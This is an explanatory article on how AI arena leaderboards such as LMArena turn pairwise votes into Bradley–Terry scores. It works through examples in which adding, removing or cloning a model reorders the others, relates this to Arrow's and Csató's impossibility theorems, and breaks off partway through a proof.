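# Does Adding or Removing a Model Reorder the Others? Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in AI Rankings Built from Pairwise Votes

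## How pairwise votes become a ranking, and five meanings of independence

An AI arena is a website that ranks AI models by having visitors compare them. A visitor types a prompt, two models answer it with their names hidden, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site uses all the votes to compute a score for each model, then lists the models from highest to lowest. The best-known site of this kind is Arena, which opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Chatbot Arena* that the site had about 50 models and 240,000 votes in January 2024. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard covered 427 models and drew on 9,241,799 votes.

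The set of models changes all the time. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists thirteen models added to the text leaderboard in September 2026 alone. People take a higher place on the list to mean a better model. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that consumers, investors and the AI companies themselves treat such rankings as credible evidence of quality. If a new model can swap two that were already there, the order of those two depends partly on which other models are present. Theorists of voting and choice discuss this problem under the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which covers several different conditions.

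### From a vote to a score

Arenas ask for comparisons because it is easier to have thousands of people say which of two answers is better than to get them to agree on what a seven out of ten looks like. Arena's users write their own prompts. Chiang and colleagues describe two buttons for undecided users, "tie" and "both are bad", and users can also keep chatting until they prefer one model. The site reveals the models' names after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast once the names are visible don't count toward the ranking. After each vote, the site draws a new pair of models.

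The votes are thinner than the total suggests. A pool of 427 models contains 90,951 possible pairs, so nine million votes come to about 100 per pair on average, and many pairs have never met at all, since models from 2023 had left before those of 2026 arrived. To place all of them on one list, Arena needs a rule that connects A's results against C with B's results against C. That rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each model *i* a single score *s<sub>i</sub>* and sets the probability that A beats B at

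$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

The odds of A over B (the chance that A wins divided by the chance that B wins) are then *e* raised to the power *s<sub>A</sub>* − *s<sub>B</sub>*, so they depend only on the gap between the two scores.

The Bradley–Terry model therefore implies the product rule, under which the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. Suppose A beats B two times in three, which is odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C three times in four, which is odds of 3 to 1. The odds of A over C must then be 6 to 1, so under the model A wins about 86% of the votes between them. Real votes may not follow this rule. A's style might do badly against C in particular, and then the true figure could be 70% or 50%.

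Arena publishes scores in Elo points, named after the chess rating system of Arpad Elo. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so the odds for any gap are 10 raised to the power gap/400. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil describe the conversion as multiplying by 400 and adding 1,000, and call it purely cosmetic. (For scores on the natural-logarithm scale of the formula above, the multiplier is 400/ln 10, or about 174.) Multiplying odds corresponds to adding points, so if 2 to 1 is a gap of 120 points and 3 to 1 is a gap of 191, then 6 to 1 is their sum, 311. The gaps at the top of the list are far smaller. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the November 2026 text board by 7 points over Gemini 4 Argon, which corresponds to winning 51 votes in 100. Hays and colleagues found in March 2026 that the model in first place won only 58%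 of its votes against the model in twentieth.

Votes can be turned into such scores in two ways. Chess federations update ratings after each game, moving points from the loser to the winner, and more points if the win was unexpected. Chatbot Arena began with this online version of Elo, in which the order of the votes matters. Suppose models A and B both start at 1,000 points, a vote can move at most 32 points, and each model wins once. If A wins first, A rises to 1,016 and B falls to 984. B's win is then mildly unexpected, so it brings B to about 1,001.5 and A to 998.5. If B wins first, the same two votes leave A in front.

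A joint fit avoids this. It takes all recorded votes at once and finds the scores that would make those votes most probable, so one win each gives A and B equal scores regardless of the order of the votes. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, switched to a joint fit in December 2023. Its *Chatbot Arena* (2023) lists "significantly more stable ratings" as a benefit. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out one advantage of the online method, which is that it follows a changing population of votes, whereas a joint fit treats all votes as coming from one fixed population. Under the joint fit, though, each model's score also depends on other models' results. For example, A's score depends on A's results against C and on how C did against everyone else.

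### Arena's rules in late 2026

Arena's policy in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, requires at least one model in every comparison to be publicly available. At least 20% of comparisons are between public models only, so up to 80% can include an unreleased one. Companies may test several unreleased variants under anonymous labels. The site usually draws public models with equal probability but shows new and leading ones more often. It lists a model only after at least 1,000 votes.

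The fit corrects for uneven sampling by weighting each vote in inverse proportion to how often such comparisons occur. Chiang and colleagues explain that the aim is to estimate the scores that would result if every pair in the pool had met equally often. Arena concludes in its policy that the scores "remain unbiased" however it sets the sampling probabilities. That claim is fair with respect to how often the models in a given pool meet, but it doesn't cover which models are in the pool. Because every pair gets equal weight, five versions of one product carry five times the weight of a single model.

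The pool also includes models that the leaderboard does not show. Arena may retire a model when a newer one in the same series appears, but it has stated in its changelog since August 2025 that votes against unlisted models, such as retired ones, still count in the fit because they carry information about the models that remain. Removing a model from the leaderboard therefore cannot reorder the others unless its votes are also removed from the calculation.

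How the current fit handles ties is less well documented. Chiang and colleagues develop their method for wins and losses and remark that it extends to ties. Arena's main text board evidently includes ties, because the leading models have roughly a quarter fewer votes on the version Arena publishes without them. Dropping ties also widens the gap between first and tenth place from 29 points to 36, as expected, since a tie is evidence that two models are close.

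Arena adds terms to the Bradley–Terry formula for things other than quality, including features of an answer's style such as its length. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats that it converts midway into anonymous comparisons. Users in these comparisons were biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. The second bias is a small but direct sign that a vote can depend on more than the two answers on the screen. Arena estimates both effects within the fit and removes them from the scores.

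Each score comes with a confidence interval, which Arena has computed by formula since July 2025 instead of by repeatedly resampling the votes. On Arena's table from November 2026, the leader has 1526 ± 10 from 4,273 votes and the runner-up 1522 ± 5 from 20,779. The intervals reflect chance variation in which votes came in. Chiang and colleagues note that they stay valid when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, but they then surround the best-fitting set of scores for the present pool. Even a narrow interval does not show how far those scores would move in a different pool.

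Recent papers disagree about whether two models can share a rank on Arena. Hays and colleagues write that Arena does not allow ties, while Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, write that it displays ties when confidence intervals overlap. Arena's own pages support Hays and colleagues. Under the rule in the 2024 paper, a model's rank was one plus the number of models whose entire interval lay above its own, so several models could hold the same rank. In November 2025 Arena replaced this with a unique rank for every model, in order of score, and moved the uncertainty into a second column, the "rank spread". The best rank in the spread is calculated by the old rule. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper bound is above the model's lower bound. On the board of 22 November 2026, Gemini 4 Neon and Meta's Muse Wonder are both listed at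 1,512 points but ranked third and fourth.

The spreads in rank are wide. The model in 100th place on the November table could be anywhere from 87th to 117th, even though its place is based on more than 51,000 votes. If two neighbouring models swap places after the pool changes, that alone is therefore weak evidence that the change had any effect beyond random noise.

### Changes that reorder no one

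A new model that enters near the top pushes every model below it down one place. This shift is harmless because it doesn't change the order of the other models. On the November table without Gemini 4 Neon, Meta's leading model was third and Anthropic's was fourth. On the board that includes Neon, they are fourth and fifth.

The other effect concerns the zero point of the scale. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gaps between scores, so adding 50 points to every score changes no prediction, and whoever fits the model has to choose where zero is. Chiang and colleagues fix one model's score at zero. Another common convention makes all scores sum to zero, so adding a very weak model raises every other model's score. A company comparing its model's score with last month's could mistake that increase for progress, even though the order of the existing models hasn't changed.

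### Five conditions, three models

A small invented example shows how the conditions called "independence" differ. Five users compare three models, A, B and C. Three users prefer A to B and B to C. The other two prefer B to C and C to A. Each user judges each pair once, which gives fifteen votes. A beats B by 3 to 2, A beats C by 3 to 2, and B beats C by 5 to 0.

*Pool independence* holds when the order of two models stays the same after a third enters or leaves, along with all its votes. A joint Bradley–Terry fit to the fifteen votes puts B about 53 points above A. Without C, only the five votes between A and B remain, and the fit puts A about 70 points above B, even though no user has changed their mind. C finishes last, but its presence determines whether A or B comes first, because B's five wins over C raise B's score more than A's three wins over C raise A's. (The fitting equations show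 why this can happen in general, not just with these numbers.) Pool independence is a property of the ranking method, and it is probably the condition that leaderboard readers have in mind.

*Arrow's independence*, from the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem on voting, concerns what happens when opinions change but the pool of models does not. It requires that the collective order of A and B depend only on how each individual orders A and B. Suppose the two users who rank A last come to dislike C, so that their ranking becomes B, then A, then C. All five users still order A and B as before, but C now loses every vote. The five direct votes between A and B therefore decide their order, and A overtakes B, so the joint fit violates Arrow's independence. This too is a condition on the ranking method, but it is defined in terms of each person's full ranking, which an arena never collects.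 Pairwise totals can hide large differences in those rankings. In one population invented by Haghtalab and colleagues, 60% of users rank six models in one order and 40% in the reverse order; in another, ten equal groups hold ten different rankings. Every pairwise result is the same in both, so no method that uses only pairwise totals can tell the two populations apart.

*Luce's axiom* concerns how voters choose, not how votes are turned into a ranking. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, as a law of individual choice, that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available. If users shown A and B choose A 60% of the time, the odds are 3 to 2. Suppose C is then shown alongside them and draws a quarter of all choices. Luce's axiom requires that A and B keep their ratio, so A gets 45% and B gets 30%. If C were a near-copy of B, it might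 instead take its share from B alone, leaving A at 60% and B at 15%, and the odds would rise to 4 to 1. The textbook version of this example uses a red bus and a blue bus. Ordinary arena votes cannot test the axiom directly because voters always see exactly two answers.

*Independence of irrelevant matches* holds when the order of two models does not depend on votes in which neither took part. With only three models, the condition is empty for A and B because every vote involves at least one of them. Suppose there is a fourth model, D, and A and B have never met. A has split its votes evenly with C, and B has split its votes evenly with D. The order of A and B then depends on the votes between C and D. If C beats D with odds of 2 to 1, a joint fit places A above B by the same odds, and if D beats C, it places B above A. This is a condition on the ranking method, and breaking it can be sensible.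 When models have faced different opponents, results among those opponents are the only way to tell which model had the harder schedule. The condition is also much narrower than pool independence, because it does not cover the votes of A against C and B against C. Removing C deletes those votes, and in the five-user case they alone caused pool independence to fail.

*Independence of clones* requires the existing models to keep their order when an exact duplicate of one of them enters the pool under another name. In the five-user case, a second copy of C widens B's lead over A without changing the order, but with less extreme win rates a second copy can reverse it. Suppose A wins 65% of votes against B and 60% against C, while B wins 80% against C, with equally many votes for every pair. A leads when the pool has one copy of C, but B leads when it has two, because two thirds of B's votes are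 then against the opponent it beats most often. This is again a condition on the ranking method, and any method with pool independence meets it, since a clone is one kind of newcomer. Clones get separate attention because a company can create them at will. Hays and colleagues study a motive for doing so that has little to do with reordering the competitors. Each copy collects its own votes, so the copies' results differ by chance, and the company profits if any of them ranks first.

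### An assumption about voters, and a property of an estimated order

The Bradley–Terry model assumes Luce's axiom, which implies that people choose among any set of options in proportion to fixed strengths. Their choices between two options then follow the Bradley–Terry formula and obey the product rule. If this were exactly true of arena voters as a body, and votes were unlimited, the gap between A and B would be the same in every pool and their order could never depend on C. But the axiom is an assumption about how voters behave, so Arena's ranking, which is computed from actual votes, may lack pool independence even though the model behind it satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives.

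It can fail when the assumption is false, even if every voter is consistent. Suppose 60% of users rank the models A, B, C and 40% rank them C, B, A. Each pairwise result is then 60 to 40. Under the product rule, however, A's odds against C should be 1.5 times 1.5, which is a 69% share. No three scores can reproduce 60% for all three pairs, so the fitted scores are a compromise that depends on which pairs are in the data. Statisticians call this misspecification, and collecting more votes does not fix it. The compromise leaves the order intact in this example but changes it in the five-user case. Haghtalab and colleagues regard this kind of misspecification as the main conceptual flaw of the approach, because people want different things from these models.

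Pool independence can also fail when the Bradley–Terry assumption is true. Hays and colleagues assume that every Arena vote follows the formula, and the order still changes because pairs of models share only tens to hundreds of votes. Adding C brings in votes between A and C and between B and C, all subject to sampling error. Because all the scores are fitted together, those errors affect the estimated gap between A and B, though the effect shrinks with more votes. So when two models swap places after a third leaves the pool, the swap alone does not show that voters violate Luce's axiom. It could also result from chance or from a mixture of consistent users with different tastes.

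## Theory: why a fitted Bradley–Terry order can depend on the pool

Chance and differences in taste both affect the order through the equations that a joint fit solves.

### What the fit balances

Let *n<sub>ij</sub>* be the number of votes between models *i* and *j*, *w<sub>ij</sub>* the number that *i* won, and *p<sub>ij</sub>* the chance of *i* beating *j* under the Bradley–Terry formula. The joint fit looks for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, which means maximising

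$$\sum_{i<j}\left[\,w_{ij}\ln p_{ij}+w_{ji}\ln(1-p_{ij})\,\right]$$

A small increase in *s<sub>i</sub>* raises the logarithm for each of *i*'s wins over *j* at the rate 1 − *p<sub>ij</sub>* and lowers it for each of *i*'s losses at the rate *p<sub>ij</sub>*. At the best scores these two effects cancel, so for every model *i*

$$\sum_j\left[\,w_{ij}(1-p_{ij})-w_{ji}\,p_{ij}\,\right]=0\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \sum_j w_{ij}=\sum_j n_{ij}\,p_{ij}$$

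The left side of the last equation is the number of votes model *i* won. The right side is the number of wins expected from the fitted scores, given the opponents it met. The equation keeps the same form if a tie counts as half a win for each model, which is how *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) treats ties on Arena.

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, call this condition the retrodictive criterion. An old argument in its favour is that nobody can conclude from a set of results alone that a team should have won more games than it did. They reply that this overlooks luck in a finite set of games, but grant that the condition is intuitive.

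Model A's equation contains the score of every opponent A has met, and each opponent's score must satisfy its own equation, so C's results against B affect where A stands relative to B. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a weakness that a dishonest voter can use, since a false vote for C over B helps A even though A took no part in that comparison. The equations also constrain only totals, so the fitted scores can mispredict A's results against both B and C as long as the two errors cancel.

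### With equal votes per pair, the fit orders models by average win rate

Suppose every pair has met *n* times, and let *W<sub>i</sub>* be model *i*'s total wins. If the sum also includes an imaginary match of *i* against itself, which adds one half, the fitting condition becomes

$$\frac{W_i}{n}+\frac12=\sum_{\text{all } j}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}$$

The right side is now the same increasing function of *s<sub>i</sub>* for every model, so a model with more wins must have a higher score. Since every model appears in the same number of votes, the fitted order is the order of average win rates.

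Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for unlimited votes on uniformly drawn pairs. They studied chatbot training, in which developers fit the same formula to human choices between two answers. They named the average win rate after the Borda count, an election rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks lower. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, restated the link as an equation in which each model's observed average win rate equals its fitted average win rate plus a small multiple of its score. The extra term comes from a penalty that keeps scores finite when, for example, one model has won every vote. Because this term also rises with the score, it does not change the order.

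An average over opponents depends on who the opponents are. When every pair of models gets the same number of votes, B finishes above A if B's total wins against the other models exceed A's by more than A's margin over B in their direct votes.

### A worked example

In an example with three models and 100 votes per pair, A beats B 55 to 45, A ties C 50 to 50, and B beats C 70 to 30.

Without C, the fit uses only the direct votes between A and B. The odds of A over B are 55 to 45, which puts A about 35 Elo points ahead. Adding C brings A's total to 55 + 50 = 105 wins and B's to 45 + 70 = 115. B now leads A by about 24 points. C has 80 wins and comes last.

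If we add a second copy of C, with the same win rates as the first and an even split between the two copies, A gains another 50 wins and B gains another 70.

| Pool | A's wins | B's wins | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 55 | 45 | A ahead by 35 points |
| A, B, C | 105 | 115 | B ahead by 24 points |
| A, B, C, copy of C | 155 | 185 | B ahead by 53 points |

A starts with a margin of 10 votes, and every copy of C gives B 20 more votes than it gives A. As copies accumulate, the direct votes count for less and less, and B's lead approaches 147 points. That is the gap between a model that wins 70% of its votes against C and one that wins 50%. (Theorems about clones make the point in general.)

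In the three-model pool, the fitted scores predict that A wins 46.6 of its 100 votes against B, but it won 55. They predict 58.4 wins for A over C, but it won 50. These errors of 8.4 votes are in opposite directions, so they cancel, and A's predicted total matches its actual total of 105. B's errors also cancel, because its predicted wins are 8.4 too high against A and 8.4 too low against C.

### The reversal needs no inconsistent voter

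Users with consistent preferences can produce exactly these win rates, even though A beats B and B beats C by a wide margin while A only ties C. Suppose every user always votes according to a fixed ranking, and 25% rank the models A, B, C; 25% rank them B, A, C; 20% rank them B, C, A; and 30% rank them C, A, B. Then 55% prefer A to B (the first and last groups), 50% prefer A to C (the first two), and 70% prefer B to C (everyone but the last group).

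B's gain comes from the 20% who rank B first, C second and A last. In their votes, B beats C and A loses to C. Nobody holds the opposite ranking, and in the other three groups A and B do equally well against C. So when C is included, B gains 20 votes per hundred on A.

Those votes are arguably worth counting, because a user who ranks another model between B and A may well see a bigger difference between them than a user who ranks them next to each other, and the direct votes can't show this. But this measure of the difference depends on which other models are in the pool, and in an arena the companies that enter models largely decide that. A rule based on majorities in the direct votes would keep A above B, since 55% of these users prefer A.

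### When the pool makes no difference

Suppose instead that the true win rates follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly and that votes are so plentiful that the observed rates equal the true ones. Then *w<sub>ij</sub>* = *n<sub>ij</sub>p<sub>ij</sub>* for every pair, and the true scores satisfy the fitting equations term by term. Removing C deletes one term from the left of A's equation and an equal term from the right. The remaining terms still balance at the same scores, so the gap between A and B is the same in every pool where votes connect them.

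When the product rule fails, the equations balance only because errors offset one another. Removing C removes some of those errors, so the scores must change for the equations to balance again.

Hamilton and colleagues give a form of the product rule that is easy to check on any three models. In three separate votes, the chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A should equal the chance of all three opposite results. In the example, the first chance is about 19% (0.55 × 0.70 × 0.50) and the second is about 7% (0.45 × 0.30 × 0.50). Under the rule, A's direct lead over B and B's lead over C imply that A should win 74% of its votes against C, but A wins half.

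Failing this check doesn't guarantee a reversal. With equal votes per pair, A stays above B under the weaker condition that A beats B directly and does at least as well as B against every other model. Every additional opponent then either helps A or makes no difference. The earlier population in which 60% of users rank the models A, B, C and 40% rank them in reverse meets this condition, because A and B each win 60% against C, so its order survived even though the product rule failed.

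The condition also holds if win rates depend on a single quality score through a curve other than the Bradley–Terry one. Thurstone's older model uses the normal distribution, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually give very similar fits. A slightly wrong curve changes the gaps between fitted scores, but it cannot change their order if each pair of models gets the same large number of votes. The order can depend on the pool when a model does better against some opponents, and worse against others, than a single score would predict.

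Results from games suggest that data rarely fit the formula exactly. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) reports that real games do not follow a Bradley–Terry model with fixed strengths. Even so, Elo and similar ratings predicted the next result better than more complex systems in several sports and games, including chess, tennis and Go. But a rating can predict most games well and still put two nearly equal players in the wrong order.

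### Voters and prompts that differ

The four groups above have fixed rankings, but the same problem arises when each group votes with some randomness and follows its own Bradley–Terry model exactly. Haghtalab and colleagues point out that a group, or "type" of user, can be defined partly by the task, so one person who wants different things from code and from poetry can count as two types.

Suppose 60% of an arena's prompts are about coding and 40% about writing. On coding prompts A beats B with odds of 9 to 1, B beats C with odds of 9 to 1, and by the product rule A beats C with odds of 81 to 1. On writing prompts B beats C with odds of 9 to 1, C beats A with odds of 9 to 1, and B beats A with odds of 81 to 1. Each kind of prompt obeys the formula perfectly. The combined votes give these win rates:

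- A beats B 54.5% of the time (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 1.2%).
- A beats C 63.3% of the time (0.6 × 98.8% + 0.4 × 10%).
- B beats C 90% of the time.

The product rule, applied to the first and third figures, predicts that A wins about 92% of its votes against C, far above the actual 63%. A leads without C, but adding C puts B first because B's average win rate is then 68% and A's is 59%. Separate rankings for coding and for writing would not depend on the pool, but the combined ranking does.

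This happens because the product rule applies to odds, while combining votes averages probabilities. Odds that follow the rule within each group do not in general follow it after averaging, even when the groups agree on the order. Suppose half of the users prefer A to B and B to C with odds of 4 to 1 each, and the other half cannot tell the models apart and vote at random. The combined rates are 65% for A over B, 65% for B over C and 72% for A over C, but the product rule requires 78% for A over C. No single set of scores reproduces all three rates, but the order of the models does not change, because A beats B directly and also does better than B against C.

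Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a vote but is missing from the data given to the fit. One of their examples is training data in which some raters judged answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, with a single score fitted to both. An arena could reduce the problem by recording more context and fitting separate rankings, but it can't record every difference between users.

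A better way of combining the same pairwise totals would not help. Procaccia and colleagues proved that even with only two voters, each following a Bradley–Terry model, no method can reliably recover the average of their scores, however many votes they cast. For example, suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes overall. Both voters may prefer A 60% of the time, which makes the average score gap 70 points. But the total would be the same if one voter preferred A 99.9% of the time and the other 20.1%, and the average gap would then be 480 points. A fitted score is therefore not a reliable measure of the quality that the average user perceives.

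### Cycles

Disagreement among users can also leave the pairwise results with no consistent order. If a third of users rank the models A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the last third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 2 to 1. Every model wins half of its votes, so the joint fit gives all three the same score.

Removing any one model leaves a clear winner. Without C, A leads B by 120 points; without A, B leads C by 120 points; and without B, C leads A. No single ranking of the three models agrees with all three results. If a second copy of C is added to the original three, B comes first and A last, because B beats C and A loses to it.

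The fit cannot detect cycles. When all votes have equal weight, the fitting equations use only each model's total wins and the number of times each pair met. In the worked example, suppose ten of A's wins over B, ten of B's wins over C and ten of C's wins over A had gone the other way. Each model loses ten wins and gains ten, so the totals are still 105, 115 and 80 and the fitted scores do not change. Yet B now beats A by 55 to 45 in their direct votes, so nobody can tell from the scores which of the two won the direct comparison. Hamilton and colleagues cite a 1963 proof that the Bradley–Terry formula is the only one for which total wins carry all the information about the models' strengths.

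### Too few votes, and the size of the pool

So far we have assumed that the win rates are the true rates among voters. In a sample of 100 votes on a pair, the standard error of a 50% win rate is about five percentage points, or 35 Elo points, so a result of 55 to 45 would be weak evidence that A is better. With 10,000 votes per pair, the standard error falls to 3.5 Elo points. If the true rates are those of the worked example, the reversal remains even with this much data.

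Chance alone can make A and B swap places when C is added. Suppose all three models are equally good and every vote is a coin toss. With 100 votes per pair, adding C typically shifts the estimated gap between A and B by about 20 points, and A and B swap places roughly one time in five. C's votes are also indirect evidence about A and B, so they reduce the standard error of the gap from 35 points to 28. With 10,000 votes per pair, the typical shift is 2 points. Equally good models keep swapping however many votes are collected, because they have no true order, but swaps between models that differ in strength die out as votes accumulate.

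Hays and colleagues proved a limit for the case where the formula is correct and any changes in order come only from chance. Adding a copy of a model changes any existing model's chance of coming first by at most a constant divided by the square root of the number of votes per pair, so quadrupling the votes halves the limit. No such limit applies when the formula is wrong.

The size of the pool matters as well, since a newcomer is one opponent among many. In the worked example C moved the gap between A and B by 59 points. In a pool of 427 roughly equal models with equal votes per pair, a newcomer against which B does 20 percentage points better than A would move the gap by about a third of a point. Ten copies of it would move the gap by about 3 points. The typical shift from chance, at 100 votes per pair, would be about a tenth of a point for one newcomer. These figures only give the scale,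 because the models on Arena range from very weak to very strong and their votes are unevenly spread. They do suggest that one newcomer to a large leaderboard can reorder only models that were almost level, while a large family of similar models could do more. (Fleisig and colleagues measured reorderings in recorded votes from 55 models.)

### Votes per pair, and what reweighting repairs

Arenas don't draw all pairs equally often. Chiang and colleagues explain that Chatbot Arena at first concentrated votes on pairs of similar strength, whose order was hardest to settle. If the product rule holds and votes are plentiful, such choices affect only the precision of the scores. Collecting ten times as many votes between A and B multiplies one term on each side of the equation by ten, and those two terms were already equal, so the equation still holds.

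When the rule fails, the order depends partly on how often the site pairs each two models, even if the pool and the voters' opinions stay the same. If the win rates in the worked example are unchanged but A and B meet 1,000 times, with 100 votes for each of the other two pairs, A leads B by about 27 points. With equal votes, it trailed by 24. The order flips when A and B meet exactly twice as often as either meets C.

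The inverse weighting that Arena announced in July 2025 addresses this. In the fitting equations, it replaces the number of wins over each opponent with the win rate against that opponent. If every pair has met, the fit again ranks the models by average win rate, with each opponent counting once. In the lopsided example, reweighting puts B back in front by 24 points, regardless of how many times A and B met. The site's sampling decisions therefore no longer tilt the scores systematically.

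But it does not make B the right answer. More users prefer A to B than the reverse, and the unweighted fit happened to match that preference because the direct votes dominated it. When no set of scores fits all the win rates, the fitted scores depend on how the pairs are weighted, and giving every pair equal weight is a convention. That convention is sensible for a fixed pool, but in a pool of 427 models, it makes the direct result between A and B only one of the 426 results in A's average.

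Reweighting also makes the estimates less precise. If one pair has 10 votes and the others have 100, each of those 10 votes counts ten times as much as a vote elsewhere, which magnifies any random variation in them. Arena reported wider confidence intervals when it made the change. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* code is public, so outsiders can refit the votes the company has released and see how much the weights affect the results.

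No weighting can correct for pairs of models that have never been compared. Chiang and colleagues' correction requires every pair to have some chance of being drawn, which fails for models that were never on the site together. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, before Arena's change, that model retirements were making its rankings unreliable. The new weights even out the existing votes, but the fit still has to rely on the product rule for pairs with no votes.

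Without the 100 votes between A and C, the remaining votes in the worked example fit the formula perfectly, with A 35 points above B and B 147 points above C. The fit predicts that A would beat C 74% of the time. If voters then compare A and C and split evenly, B moves into first place, even though no model has entered or left the pool.

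## Theory: which independence conditions can hold together

Arena could replace the Bradley–Terry fit with another method, but related theorems limit what any replacement can do. The best known is Kenneth Arrow's, from around 1950.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow considered a list of at least three options and a finite number of voters, each of whom ranks all the options. A voting rule turns these rankings into one collective ranking, which may contain ties. The theorem is that no rule meets all four of these conditions:

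- The rule produces a collective ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If every voter puts A above B, the collective ranking does too (unanimity).
- The collective order of A and B depends only on how each voter orders A and B (Arrow's independence).
- No voter is a dictator, meaning someone whose preferences the collective ranking always follows, whatever everyone else thinks.

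The proof shows that any rule with the first three properties has a dictator. Suppose the collective ranking puts A above B whenever everyone in some group prefers A to B and everyone else prefers B to A. Now suppose the group ranks A first, B second and C third, while everyone else puts B first and orders A and C as they like. The collective ranking puts A above B by assumption and B above C because every voter does, so it puts A above C. Arrow's independence makes the collective order of A and C depend only on how voters order those two. The group's preference for A over C therefore prevails however everyone else orders them, and similar arguments show the same for every other pair.

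Any such group of two or more voters contains a smaller one with the same power. Split the group into parts P and Q. Let P rank the options A, B, C, let Q rank them B, C, A, and let all remaining voters rank them C, A, B. P and Q both prefer B to C, so the collective ranking has B above C. If it has A above C, it agrees with P against everyone else on that pair. If it doesn't, it must have B above A, which agrees with Q against everyone else. By unanimity, all the voters together form a group with this power, so repeating this step leaves a single voter, the dictator.

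### What carries over to pooled votes

An arena's table of pairwise totals contains no individual rankings, so nobody can check Arrow's independence condition against it. The nearest substitute requires the order of models A and B to depend only on the votes between them.

With that substitute, Arrow's impossibility result also holds for pooled tables. Anyone could apply a method for such tables to an ordinary election by first tallying the ballots pair by pair. The tally counts all voters equally, so none of them could be a dictator. If the method also ranked every table, respected unanimity and used only direct votes, it would be a rule that Arrow proved impossible.

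Pool independence leads to the same conclusion by a shorter argument. If the order of A and B stays the same when any third model is removed, it stays the same when all the others are removed and only the direct votes between A and B remain. In a pool of two, any reasonable method puts the model with more wins first. A method with pool independence must therefore follow the majority on every pair, which no ranking can do when the majorities form a cycle.

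Treating narrow majorities as ties doesn't help. Suppose three users rank the models A, B, C; B, A, C; and A, C, B. A beats B by 2 to 1, B beats C by 2 to 1, and A beats C by 3 to 0. If 2 to 1 counts as a tie, A is tied with B and B with C, so the ranking must also tie A with C, even though all three users prefer A. Counting 2 to 1 as a win avoids this, but other votes can then produce a cycle of three 2-to-1 majorities, which no ranking can match.

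Other parts of Arrow's setting fit arenas badly. His unanimity condition rarely applies when thousands of people vote, because hardly any model wins every vote against another. Arrow also assumes that each voter ranks every option, but many pairs of models on Arena have never been compared. Under pool independence, there would be no votes to settle the order of those pairs. Pooled tables can also contain patterns that consistent rankings cannot produce, such as a cycle of three models in which each wins 90% of its votes against the next. If every voter gave a full ranking, the three percentages could add up to at most 200, because no single ranking agrees with all three results.

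The theorem concerns every possible table, so the conditions can still hold together on particular ones. If majorities in the actual votes never cycle and every pair of models has met, ranking the models by majority satisfies pool independence. The independence condition can also be relaxed. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday, 2020) weakens Arrow's independence and shows that the weaker version, together with five common axioms, singles out a voting rule called Split Cycle.

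### Counting wins

A separate line of theory starts from tables of results. In 1980 Ariel Rubinstein studied round-robin tournaments, in which every pair of players meets once and one of them wins. Csató (2016), in *An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons*, traces independence of irrelevant matches to Rubinstein's paper, which combined it with two other axioms. One is that the players' names make no difference, and the other is that if A is at least level with B and one of A's losses becomes a win, A must finish ahead of B. Rubinstein proved that ranking players by their number of wins is the only method that meets all three. A win has to count the same whoever the loser is, because judging the loser's strength would mean looking at matches without A or B.

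When every pair has the same number of votes, a Bradley–Terry fit also orders models by total wins, so it too meets independence of irrelevant matches. It still fails pool independence. Suppose a pool has four models and each pair has met 100 times. A beats B 55 to 45 and ties C 50 to 50, B beats C 70 to 30, and A and B each beat D 60 to 40. B ranks above A, with 175 wins to 165, and no change in the votes between C and D affects either total. But removing C takes 70 wins from B and only 50 from A, which puts A ahead by 115 to 105.

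Equal schedules are a special case. For uneven schedules, Gonzalez-Diaz, Hendrickx and Lohmann (2014), in *Paired comparisons analysis*, compared several ranking methods on 14 properties, as counted by Csató (2014) in *Methodological and applicational issues of paired comparison based ranking*. Maximum-likelihood Bradley–Terry and generalised row sum were among the best performers. Generalised row sum takes each player's wins minus losses and corrects for the results of opponents, of opponents' opponents and so on. An earlier version, *Paired Comparisons Analysis* (2011), reported that fair bets, a method popular among voting theorists, failed some arguably important properties.

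Gonzalez-Diaz and colleagues considered independence of irrelevant matches among other properties, but called it "a property one would rather not have" when schedules differ. Csató proved a theorem that supports this view.

### A clash on four models

The theorem concerns self-consistency, the condition that a model with a better record against equally strong or stronger opponents should rank higher, where an opponent's strength is its place in the same ranking. Suppose models A and B have the same number of votes, and A's votes can be paired one to one with B's so that in every pair A did at least as well as B, against an opponent ranked at least as high. Then A must rank at least as high as B, and strictly higher if A had a better result or a higher-ranked opponent in any pair.

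Csató proved that no method meets both self-consistency and independence of irrelevant matches. The proof needs only four models that have met in a ring: A with B, B with C, C with D, and D with A, one vote each. Every vote is a tie except that D beats C. Self-consistency then fixes the order of A and B:

- A and C have the same opponents, B and D. A tied with both, while C tied with B and lost to D, so A ranks above C.
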